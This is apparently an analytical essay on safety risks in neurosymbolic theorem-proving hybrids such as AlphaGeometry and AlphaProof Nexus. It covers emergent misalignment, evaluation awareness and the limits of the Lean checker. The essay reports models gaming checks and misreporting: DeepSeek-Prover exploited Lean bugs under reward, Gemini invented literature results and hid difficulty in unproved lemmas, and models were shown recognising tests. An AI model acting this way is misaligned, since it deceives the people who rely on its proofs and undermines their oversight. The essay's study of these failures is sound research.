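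A real component may go through far more training than that. AlphaGeometry 2's pretrained network was fine-tuned on 200 billion tokens, about 275 times as many, all of them geometry instead of a mixture. That may well be enough to overwrite most of what a network with 3.3 billion weights had learned about people. But Michaud and colleagues found that skills they had tried to remove from small networks often partly returned after a little retraining. None of these studies tested whether a persona survives fine-tuning on the scale of AlphaGeometry 2's.

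AlphaGeometry 2's two kinds of network would make a good test because they trained on the same geometry from different starting weights. Researchers could train both on the same small amount of ordinary text and harmful advice. If the pretrained network became broadly misaligned after far fewer examples than the other, some persona must have survived the geometry training. However, after so much geometry, a network might answer every question with geometry, as Betley and colleagues' base model answered every question with code.

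### What an active persona would change in a hybrid

None of these studies activated a persona in a component of a working hybrid and measured how the component's proposals changed. Nearly all used conversations or multiple-choice questions, but they offer some clues about what would happen in a hybrid.

A persona can appear only if the task leaves room for it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had a language model rate how much room each prompt leaves for a harmful but coherent answer. A question about a risky investment leaves a lot, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves little. After harmful fine-tuning, models gave more misaligned answers to prompts that left more room.

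By this measure, a geometry component leaves almost no room for a persona to show, because all it can do is propose points that are either useful or useless. At worst, a bad persona could lead the component to propose useless points, and the system would solve fewer problems.

How far misalignment spreads also depends on the kind of task. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers in three subjects and four kinds of task, such as giving advice and writing summaries. Misalignment spread easily between subjects within the same task, but less easily between tasks. A component that picked up a bad persona from training on harmful advice might therefore show little of it when writing proofs.

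Not every bad persona would produce wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, it recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors, although steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. If the toxic persona also leaves mathematical accuracy unchanged, a component with that persona could go on proposing good proof steps, and nobody could detect the change from the number of problems it solves.

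An ordinary safety test could miss the change as well. Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers became more common when the format resembled the training data, such as when the model had to answer in Python. In some models the problem appeared only in that format. A component could therefore pass a test in plain conversation and still misbehave in the formal language it works in. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Examining a component's internal features may therefore reveal a problem earlier than testing its answers would.

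A component affected by emergent misalignment might not act like a consistent harmful character. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had four leading models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing various characters. After training on insecure code, the models were on average 65% less consistent when playing one character, and their answers varied 55% more between characters. When the fine-tuned models played no character, their answers clustered near the top of the scale, which did not happen when the original models played toxic characters.

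The two accounts imply different failures in a hybrid. A component that has taken on a coherent bad persona might fail purposefully, for example by going easy on any other AI system it reviews. A component with damaged characters would more likely be erratic, and its failures would be less likely to coincide with those of other systems. Both accounts could be partly right, since steering with a single feature clearly controls much of the behaviour.

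General assistants have more opportunities to show a persona than geometry networks do. In AlphaProof Nexus, for example, Gemini comments on proofs and ranks drafts. The third claim is therefore more plausible for a hybrid that uses a general assistant than for AlphaGeometry 2, although nobody has tested it in either.

### Why a network trained only on geometry has no persona to activate

One engine generated every proof in the first AlphaGeometry's training data, so the formula for predicting text, which sums over possible speakers, has only one term. Working out who wrote a proof wouldn't improve the network's predictions, so training doesn't push it to represent different kinds of author. If the network hasn't learned to represent a careful speaker or a malicious one, fine-tuning can't shift the odds from one to the other.

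Fine-tuning such a network on useless constructions would presumably make it a worse geometry solver, but its notation cannot express contempt for people or loyalty to other AI systems.

One experiment shows that a narrow lesson can spread without any persona. Askin and colleagues pretrained a small network from scratch on sequences of meaningless tokens. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer. In one task, the network could give either the last item of a sequence or the first. The researchers trained the network to prefer one kind of answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the other kind in one task and one subject. The switch spread to other subjects and, less strongly, to other tasks. It spread further when the network had already learned the fine-tuned task well.

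The network only needed to have already learned two ways of answering. AlphaGeometry's data came from a single source and has no obvious equivalent to those two ways. If a team mixed correct proofs with deliberately flawed ones, a network trained from scratch might learn both styles, and a little fine-tuning could then make it favor the flawed style on many kinds of problem. That would be a real fault, but it would concern proofs rather than people. The argument also depends on the data having been made by a program rather than a language model.

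Components on step 3 are harder to judge. AlphaProof's network trained on public code and mathematical text written by people of varying skill. Some public code is malicious, and comments can be sarcastic, so the network might have learned to distinguish a few kinds of author, though far fewer than a general model does. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder, which shows that specialising in code doesn't make a model immune. But that model belongs to a general-purpose family and could produce remarks about ruling the world, so it had evidently learned from much more than code. The result therefore tells us little about a network that has seen only code and mathematics.

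## Can a component know that it is an AI and where it is running?

A component with a bad persona might misbehave wherever its task leaves room for it, so a good test could reveal the problem. Situational awareness would make the problem harder to find, because a component that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. To do that, it would need three things:

1. General facts about AI, such as what language models are, who makes them, and how developers train and test them.
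2. Clues in its input about where it is running and what people will do with its output.
3. The ability to connect the facts with the clues, apply them to itself, and act on the result.

To know that it is an AI and where it is running, a component needs facts about AI systems, which come from its training data, and clues about its situation, which come from whatever the hybrid's designers put into the input. AlphaGeometry's network has neither, while Gemini has both when it works in AlphaProof Nexus. A pretrained model that receives only formal notation is harder to judge.

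### Definitions and early tests

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and use models of its kind, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that these facts are about itself. Philosophers call this last part self-locating knowledge. In the paper's example, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A later survey, *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), also requires that the model act on what it knows.

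Berglund and colleagues tested whether models can use a fact from training when nothing in the prompt mentions it, which is one ability that situational awareness needs. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One set of descriptions said that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The correct response was in German, though the prompt contained neither "Pangolin" nor "German", and the models could not write out any reasoning first.

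The models failed when the training data repeated each description in the same words. When it included 300 paraphrases of each description, they succeeded if the prompt named the chatbot, and partly succeeded if they had to combine two facts, as in the Latent AI example. Larger models did better. This suggests that a model can most easily use facts it has read in many different wordings. The web describes well-known AI systems in many different wordings.

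In 2023, Berglund and colleagues thought that base models like GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best. The following year, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, a much broader test with over 13,000 questions in seven categories. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that one set of these questions tests whether a model can recognise that it is being evaluated. Much of the later research focuses on this ability, called evaluation awareness.

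### How well current models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so four out of five gives 0.8.

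The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen one from real use, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, and Google's newest was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in AlphaProof Nexus. All three companies have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

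Li and colleagues built on an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which models scored up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. AlphaProof Nexus uses Gemini as an agent, so this figure may be the more relevant one, although the two benchmarks used different transcripts and models.

The models respond partly to a transcript's style rather than its purpose. All the models that Li and colleagues checked for this rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and the researchers had to correct for it.

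The benchmark also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. To find out whether models think about being tested unprompted, researchers read their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite two such results. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, showed such remarks rising from 20% to 80% during training. Models can also recognise a test without writing about it, so these figures are minimums.

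In a third method, researchers train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell from a model's activations whether a prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked for all six models it covers, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights and found that evaluation awareness grows with model size, following a power law.

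A probe can succeed because test prompts look different from ordinary ones, even if the model has no concept of a test. Experiments that change the activations are better evidence. Li and colleagues cite several, including some by Anthropic, in which strengthening or removing the directions linked to evaluation awareness changed how models behaved on safety tests. So recognising a test affects how at least some models behave.

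### What each component receives

All the input to AlphaGeometry's network is in geometry notation. For the theorem about the base angles of an isosceles triangle, with corners P, Q and R, it could look like this:

`triangle p q r; p q = p r ? eqangle q p q r r q r p`

If the network has already proposed some points for the problem, those follow in the same notation. The network then continues the text.

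AlphaGeometry 2's networks receive the problem and three lists of facts, which Chervonyi and colleagues call the analysis string:

1. Facts that the engine can already prove. Here these include `cong p q p r`, which means that PQ and PR are equally long.
2. Further facts that the engine could prove if the goal were true, including the goal itself.
3. Further facts that hold numerically in the diagram but that the engine can't prove either way. In a larger diagram, one might be `coll p s t`, which means that P, S and T lie on one line.

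The second list helps the network work backwards from the goal, and the third points to facts that may be worth proving, but all three lists contain only geometry.

AlphaProof Nexus gives Gemini far more. The main part of the input is a Lean file. For a theorem much easier than those it works on, the file might contain:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
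  sorry
```

This states that the sum of two even numbers is even, and `sorry` marks the missing proof. Comments in the file show which parts Gemini may edit.

The file comes with about a page of instructions in English. Tsoukalas and colleagues tell Gemini that it is "a world-class mathematician and Lean 4 expert" and that some of the problems may be open ones. They explain that Lean will report errors after every edit and that Gemini's work will be lost if the final file doesn't compile. They add that only the file passes to the next session, so Gemini should leave its findings in it as comments.

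These instructions give Gemini the role of a human expert and don't mention that it is an AI. But human mathematicians don't have a limited number of tool calls or forget everything between sessions except the contents of one file. A model that has read about AI agents could easily work out what kind of system the instructions are for.

The full agent's input can also include earlier drafts with their ratings, AlphaProof's results on the unproved steps, and background reading from a mathematician. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranks the drafts in the role of a tournament judge and also receives AlphaProof's results, so it could infer that it is reviewing another AI's work.

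The table compares what each input reveals to a reader with enough background knowledge.

| Component | About the task | About the developer | About the engine or checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's network | One geometry theorem | Nothing directly, though the notation is distinctive | That it has not yet proved the theorem |
| AlphaGeometry 2's networks | One geometry theorem and facts about its diagram | Nothing directly, though the notation is distinctive | Which facts it can prove, with and without the goal |
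| Gemini in AlphaProof Nexus | A theorem, how hard it may be, and sometimes its background | In the full agent, AlphaProof's name points to Google DeepMind | Lean's name, its error messages, and what happens if the file does not compile |

### Clues are useless without the facts

AlphaGeometry's network runs only when the engine is stuck, so receiving a problem is a small clue about its situation. The network can't use this clue because it was trained only on geometry. It learned patterns in the engine's proofs, which is a kind of knowledge about its surroundings, but it had no way to learn that a program produces those proofs or that the network is part of a larger system.

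AlphaGeometry 2 shows that better clues about the system don't enable a network trained only on geometry to know that it is an AI or where it is running. Its networks receive three lists that give a fairly detailed account of what the engine can and can't prove. A person who knew how the system worked could infer a good deal from these lists, but for the networks trained from scratch they are only more geometry that helps to predict the next point.

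The input also has the same form in training and in use. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that no model can distinguish two stages if they are identical. Because olympiad problems are more symmetrical than the training problems, a linear probe might separate the two sets of problems even in a network trained from scratch, but that would only show that the network encodes symmetry.

Gemini has the background knowledge to interpret its clues. Its training data included material on Lean, AI agents and probably AlphaProof, and Li and colleagues found that it can often tell a test from real use. It therefore has what it needs to think about its situation while it works on a proof, but Tsoukalas and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

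Gemini could also mistake real research for a test, because a short theorem with its proof left blank looks a lot like a benchmark question. This would do no harm if the model behaves better when tested, but a model that deliberately underperforms on tests to hide its abilities would do worse at the research.

Designers include these clues because they are useful. Without the note about later sessions, for instance, Gemini might not write down what it had learned. Designers could remove AlphaProof's name without losing much, but an agent that works over many sessions needs to know roughly how those sessions relate to each other.

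### A pretrained model that receives only notation

AlphaGeometry 2's pretrained network receives only geometry, and AlphaProof's own network receives only unfinished Lean proofs. Pretraining may have given these networks some of the facts needed to recognize that they are AIs and where they are running, but their inputs contain very few clues.

How many facts about AI the two networks have learned depends on their pretraining data. Mathematics datasets probably contain little about AI, but code may contain more than expected. Berglund and colleagues note that public code and research papers describe how people train and test language models, so AlphaProof's network may well have been trained on some of this. Size is not an obstacle, since both networks have about 3 billion weights, well within the range in which probes have found evaluation awareness. However, the probes tested general language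 models, and long training on geometry or proofs may have overwritten much of what these networks had learned about AI.

Formal notation can be a clue. Trinh and colleagues described AlphaGeometry's language in *Nature* in January 2024, and Chervonyi and colleagues have released 27 olympiad problems and their solutions in the newer version of it. A model later pretrained on public code may have read this notation next to the names of the system and the contest, and could then recognise an unlabelled problem in the notation as an AlphaGeometry test problem. Berglund and colleagues worry that a model could similarly recognise a test because it has read a paper about it.

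The model would still have to get from "this is AlphaGeometry's notation" to "I am part of AlphaGeometry, and this is a test". That takes at least two steps, and AlphaGeometry 2's networks have nowhere to write them down. A typical proposal looks like this:

`x00 s : cong s p s q (00) coll s q r (01)`

It specifies a point S on the line QR that is equally far from P and Q. The models that Berglund and colleagues tested, including GPT-3, had only partial success at combining two facts without writing out their reasoning, and GPT-3 was much larger than these components. Today's leading models would probably do better, but I doubt a small network trained for so long to propose points would make this inference.

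InternGeometry is a more serious case because its much larger language model writes out its reasoning and could take the two steps that way, though people could read that reasoning. Its developers also trained the model with reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues cite a finding that such training, aimed only at improving abilities, led OpenAI's o3 to reason about how it would be evaluated.

Researchers could test the middle case by training the same kind of probe on both of AlphaGeometry 2's text networks, the pretrained one and the one trained from scratch. Each probe would have to distinguish well-known olympiad problems from new ones of the same style and difficulty. If only the pretrained network's probe succeeded, that network would probably be recognising the famous problems, but this would not show that it knew anything about itself.

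If a general model keeps its knowledge of AI, restricting it to notation removes most of the clues about its situation but not that knowledge. An engineer who later adds a paragraph of English instructions could supply the missing clues without changing any weights.

### Narrow networks that plan

One objection is that a network can be dangerous without being trained on text about AI, because narrow networks can also plan ahead and pursue the wrong goal. There is good evidence that they can do both.

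Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe of its activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activations on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's next move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Altering these plans changed the network's moves accordingly.

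A narrow network can also learn a proxy goal, one that leads to good results in training but isn't what its developers wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

The networks in geometry hybrids may look ahead too, since they learn to predict the engine's deductions as well as new points. When Chervonyi and colleagues had AlphaGeometry 2's networks write full proofs without the engine, most individual steps were valid, but the networks could not complete the proofs. A network that can predict what the engine will deduce from a new point might well use that prediction when choosing which point to add.

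A plan can contain only what the network can represent. Leela's network can give up a queen to win ten moves later, but it can't plan to lose a game so that its developers underestimate it, because it can't represent developers or their beliefs. Similarly, a geometry network could learn to give high scores to points that rarely help. That would be a real fault, but its severity would not depend on who was watching.

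A narrow network could learn to behave differently during tests if its training rewarded it for doing so. Suppose a team added an input that was 1 during inspections and 0 otherwise, and rewarded different moves in each case. The network would soon behave differently during inspections without knowing what an inspection was. The team could prevent this by leaving out the input or by rewarding the same moves in both cases.

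A general model doesn't need such training. It was trained on text about tests, so it could recognise a new kind of test the first time it is given one, and change its behaviour before anyone has rewarded it for doing so.

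## How much of the component's behaviour does the symbolic part block?

If the symbolic part stopped everything harmful, it would hardly matter whether the component had a bad persona or could recognise a test. AlphaGeometry comes close to this, because its network can only suggest points and the engine does the rest. In a hybrid built on Lean, the checker rejects false proofs very reliably, but three kinds of trouble can still get past it:

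1. The formal statement may not mean what people think it means.
2. The component may make a bad choice among the outputs that the checker accepts, or offer nothing useful.
3. A bug in the checker may let a false proof through.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean's front end reads a file, runs the tactics and reports errors. The tactics build a complete formal proof, and a smaller program called the kernel then checks every step, so a faulty tactic shouldn't be able to produce a false theorem.

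Lean's manual sets out the limits of this guarantee in Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. The manual also separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones that try to mislead. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group, and recommends stricter checks for them. From weakest to strictest, the checks are:

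1. **Tick marks in the editor.** They show that the kernel accepted this proof, but an earlier theorem that it relies on may still have a gap.
2. **A list of axioms.** This reveals such gaps, along with any extra assumptions that the proof uses.
3. **lean4checker.** This program runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that registered a theorem without a proper check.
4. **comparator.** This program compares the theorem with a trusted copy, builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, and can run it through several independently written kernels.

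Even after the last check, users have to trust Lean's logic, the sealed environment and comparator itself. They also have to assume that no bug affects all the kernels at once and that the trusted copy of the theorem has the right meaning.

### How much each component can pass through

Adding a new point to a geometry problem can't make a false theorem true. Adding the midpoint of a side, for example, doesn't change the triangle. People or another program have already set the statement to be proved, and the engine makes every deduction. Unless the engine has a bug, a bad suggestion from the network can only waste time.

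A rough count shows how little the first AlphaGeometry's network can express in one proposal. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, its language defines each point by at most two conditions, such as lying on a certain line. Assume that there are nine kinds of condition, that the diagram already has 20 points, and that each condition names three of them. That gives

9 × 20³ = 72,000 possible conditions, and 72,000² ≈ 5 billion pairs of conditions.

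Picking one of 5 billion options conveys about 32 bits of information, as much as four characters of plain text. The search allows at most 16 proposals in a row, which together convey about 500 bits. The count of 5 billion leaves out some angle conditions, which name more points, but includes many pairs that are equivalent or impossible.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives average output lengths for two language models that write whole proofs in Lean, one with 7 billion weights and one with 671 billion. A typical construction in AlphaGeometry 2's notation takes 14 tokens, or about 2.3 bits per token. The table uses the same rate for Lean, which is an assumption.

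| Output | Tokens | Rough capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One geometry construction | 14 | 32 bits |
| Sixteen geometry constructions | 224 | 500 bits |
| Lean proof by the smaller model | 443 | 1,000 bits |
| Lean proof by the larger model | 762 | 1,800 bits |
| Reasoning and Lean proof by the larger model | 6,752 | 16,000 bits |

The Lean figures come from school competition problems, and research problems take far more writing. In AlphaProof Nexus, the full agent can make up to 90 edits per session and run up to 3,000 sessions per problem, for a maximum of 270,000 edits.

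The difference in what the outputs can contain matters more than the difference in length. A geometry construction contains only a point and its conditions, but a Lean file can contain new definitions, intermediate results, comments in English, and programs that run while Lean processes the file. According to the Lean manual, these programs can do anything on the user's computer, so a malicious one could cause harm before the kernel checks any steps. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore ran Lean in an isolated environment.

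Lean ignores comments, so it does not check whether they are accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the larger model often put short English remarks into its proofs, even in the mode meant to produce proofs without written reasoning. Those remarks were harmless, but in AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini's comments pass from one session to the next and can affect later attempts. Only a person reading the comments would notice if they were misleading.

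AlphaProof's own network falls in between, since it writes one tactic at a time.

### Choices that a checker does not judge

For a plain theorem, it usually makes little difference which valid proof the component finds. The component's choices matter more when it also fills in part of the problem. For example, when AlphaProof Nexus chose the step sizes for an optimisation algorithm, Lean confirmed that the algorithm converges at the stated rate, but not that it would work well in practice.

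AlphaEvolve leaves more room for bad choices, since its evaluators measure only what the user specified. If two programs get the same score and one has a security hole, the score doesn't favour the safe one. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned models wrote this kind of code, which works but is insecure.

A checker also can't show why a component failed. AlphaProof Nexus failed on most of the Erdős problems, almost certainly because they are very hard. If Gemini had deliberately underperformed on a few of them, Lean's output would have looked much the same.

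### A correct proof of the wrong statement

AlphaGeometry 2's engine works only in geometry notation, so someone has to translate each problem first. Chervonyi and colleagues tried to automate this with Gemini. They translated several dozen problems by hand as examples, asked Gemini for five translations of each new problem, and had it combine the five into one. Gemini translated 33 of the 44 olympiad problems that the notation can express, and made almost no mistakes on easier ones.

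A foundation model that translates problems for the symbolic engine can introduce errors even into a hybrid whose proposing network was trained from scratch. The engine would reason correctly from a wrong translation and could not detect the mistake, because it never receives the original wording.

The symbolic part can help expose some bad translations. AlphaGeometry 2 has to find a diagram that satisfies all the conditions, which is impossible if they contradict each other. It found one for 43 of the 44 problems. Trinh and colleagues report that the first AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 olympiad problem left one of the translated premises unused. In that case the result was a more general theorem, but an unused premise can also signal a bad translation. Neither clue would reveal a translation that is consistent and provable but states a different problem.

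People make such mistakes too. Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved, 125 and 741(i), ask about the "density" of a set of whole numbers. The Lean versions first used natural density, which is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. Some sets have no natural density because this share never settles on one value. Every set has a lower and an upper density, which are the lowest and highest values that the share keeps approaching.

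The agent proved both statements using natural density, and Lean correctly accepted the proofs. The problems were then changed to use lower density in one and upper density in the other, and the agent solved the new versions too. The ambiguity came from the original wording, not from Gemini.

Something similar happened with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two collections of functions are the same. The agent solved it for functions with real values, but Green explained that he had meant complex values. The researchers then found a likely counterexample numerically, and the agent proved that it works.

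For the number sequences, Gemini wrote the formal statements as well as the proofs, so a single misreading could have affected both. Tsoukalas and colleagues guarded against this by making the agent first prove that each formal definition gives the right opening terms. If a sequence starts 1, 2, 5, 14, a definition that gives 1, 2, 5, 15 fails this check. They also reviewed the results by hand and counted only the 44 proofs whose statements were correct and not already proved.

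*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) estimates how often the formal statements in miniF2F, a standard benchmark of competition problems in Lean, fail to match the original problems. In an audit of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs, an automatic comparison of meaning flagged 15.2% of the items in the test half as mismatches. The method is crude, but its figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on experts' judgements. The benchmark supplied the statements, so the prover did not cause these errors.

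### What Gemini writes when it cannot find a proof

Tsoukalas and colleagues also took a random sample of the problems that AlphaProof Nexus had failed to solve and examined the highest-rated draft for each. They found two common faults.

The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one intermediate result, usually the original theorem slightly reworded, and left it unproved. The rest of the draft could then look like steady progress. The researchers explicitly told the agent not to do this, but it continued.

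Second, several of the top drafts relied on unproved results that the agent described as established in the mathematical literature. The researchers checked these results and found that the agent had invented them.

Lean stopped both kinds of draft from counting as proofs, because each still contained the marker for a missing proof. In an ordinary written argument, a reader might have accepted the invented results. This is strong evidence that a checker helps when the component is unreliable.

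However, Lean did not stop the faulty drafts from influencing the search. Gemini 3.0 Flash had ranked them above the other drafts, so later sessions were likely to build on them. Lean had no part in the ranking, and one general model ranked another's drafts highly even though they contained empty or invented steps. We can't tell how often this happened overall, because the researchers looked only at top-ranked drafts from failed problems, all of which must have had a gap somewhere.

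Gemini may have been imitating how mathematicians write, with phrases such as "by a well-known result", and these results don't show any intent to deceive. AlphaGeometry's network can't make either mistake because it can't state an intermediate result or refer to the literature.

### False proofs that an old version of Lean let through

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 for each that it rejected. The researchers were surprised that the smaller version of the model solved 13 university competition problems that the larger version could not. The smaller version often used an unusual technique involving the sizes of sets, which Ren and colleagues described as a skill it had discovered through reinforcement learning.

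Some of the component's behaviour got around the checker. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on a Lean users' forum, lists at least three false proofs, one for a miniF2F problem and two for university problems by the smaller model. All of them exploited a bug in the front end of the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used. Certain combinations of ordinary commands made the front end drop an error message, and the theorem never reached the kernel. Rute found it suspicious that the smaller model so often used the technique described in the paper, because that technique can trigger the same bug.

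A Lean developer explains in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, a thread started by Thomas Zhu (2025), that this was a user interface bug. The kernel had not accepted anything false, and no later proof could build on the supposed theorem. Anyone who then checked whether the theorem existed would have found that it didn't. The developer thinks people who run AI provers are responsible for checking.

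Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by only one problem. When Yang and colleagues audited 438 released DeepSeek proofs for that benchmark, the kernel accepted them all, so the false proof was presumably no longer among them. But during training, the model had received the same reward for exploiting a bug as for writing a valid proof.

### A false disproof that passed two kernels

Rute (2025) wrote in December that AI systems had rarely exploited quirks in Lean but might do so more often. A more serious case followed in July 2026, involving the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep applying the same rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1.

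On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a kernel that another developer had written in a different programming language. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from the Lean developers' published account of what went wrong.

The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the false step was in that part. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug made it accept the form in which the step was written. The front end would have caught the error, so the disproof used a program to send the definition straight to the kernel.

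Nanoda's developer had fixed the second bug about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. On 28 July another user reduced the problem to a short example and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. They acknowledge in their release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), that the bug could get past even comparator, the strictest check in the manual.

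More bugs turned up once people looked for them. The notes for the next main release, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five fixes for bugs that could let the kernel accept something false, including the one behind the Collatz case. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

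These bugs do not make Lean untrustworthy for ordinary work. The Collatz disproof needed specially written code that a mathematician would be very unlikely to write by accident. People who accept files from an AI system without reading them are most at risk, and hybrids are normally run this way.

### Does exploiting a checker take a foundation model?

A commenter in Rute's first thread argues that any model trained by reinforcement learning will use an exploit once it finds one, because training rewards the resulting proof as if it were correct. On this view, the model needs enough attempts to find the exploit, but no knowledge of proof checkers or wish to cheat.

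In each round of training, DeepSeek's larger model attempted 256 problems 32 times each, for a total of 8,192 proofs, and the smaller model had the same kind of training. If one proof in 100,000 triggered a bug by chance, the model would encounter the bug about once every 12 rounds. The training method compares the 32 attempts at a problem with each other, so if the other attempts all fail, only the false proof is rewarded, and the model learns to produce more like it.

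The comparison between DeepSeek's two models also supports this view. The suspicious technique was common in the smaller model's proofs and absent from the larger model's, although the larger model presumably knew more about Lean and software in general. Zhu also thinks the model found the bug through a very large number of random attempts. But both models started from pretrained weights, so the case doesn't prove that a network trained from scratch would do the same. Such a network would at least need to be able to write the commands that trigger the bug.

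Search can have a similar effect without any reward in training. AlphaGeometry tries thousands of points in a round and stops as soon as the engine reports a proof. If an unusual point triggers a fault in the engine, a long search may well try it. This could be how the system produced its one known faulty proof, which rests on an unproved assumption about the diagram. AlphaGeometry 2 states more of its assumptions, such as that two points are distinct, which makes them easier to check.

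The other view is that broad knowledge makes exploits much easier to find, and most of the evidence for it comes from 2026. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found a different kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a flaw outside the kernel that made Lean mark a nonsensical proof as checked. Researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, had been using GPT-5.6 to review code. One of Lean's developers suggested that strong models' ability to find such bugs might also explain why the two bugs behind the Collatz disproof were discovered so close together.

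Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model he used had read the report of nanoda's bug. A general model can read bug reports and the source code of both kernels, while a network trained only on geometry, or even only on finished Lean proofs, has no such information.

In all these cases, people were working with the models, and at least Trail of Bits was deliberately reviewing code. The cases show that general models are good at finding bugs in checkers, which also helps developers fix those bugs, but they don't show that a model inside a hybrid would look for bugs by itself.

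Reward and knowledge probably matter for different kinds of exploit. A model can stumble on a single bug that ordinary commands trigger, but it is far less likely to get past two kernels by luck. If each bug has an independent one in 100,000 chance of appearing in a given proof, both appear together in one of every 10 billion proofs on average. At 8,192 proofs per round, that would take more than a million rounds, and a proof that exploited only one bug would earn no reward. A model that has read about both bugs can combine them on purpose. A second kernel therefore adds much more protection against a component that can only stumble on bugs than against one that can study how both kernels work.

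## Do hybrids built on different foundation models fail together?

Lean can reject a bad proof but can't supply a missing one, so a team might back up a hybrid built on Gemini with a second hybrid built on another company's model. The second hybrid helps only if it solves problems the first one fails to solve. Studies of ordinary language models suggest that the two would fail together more often than they would by chance, though less often than two copies of the same hybrid. But those studies tested models without a symbolic part, and adding search and a checker could make shared failures much more or much less common.

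### The chance that both fail

Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s. They wanted to know how much safety a company gains by having separate teams write the same program, so that one version can cover for another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the fact that some cases are harder than others. Let a be the chance that a randomly chosen team's version fails on a particular case. If two teams work independently, both versions fail on that case with chance a². Averaging over all cases gives

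P(both fail) = mean of a² = (mean of a)² + variance of a.

The first term is what we would expect if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. So even programs written by teams that never communicate will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because they all tend to fail on the hard cases.

Two versions of a program can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a made-up example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. An average version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 0.0034% of the time. In the example they do so 0.37% of the time, 110 times as often, because nearly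 all failures come from the same two inputs.

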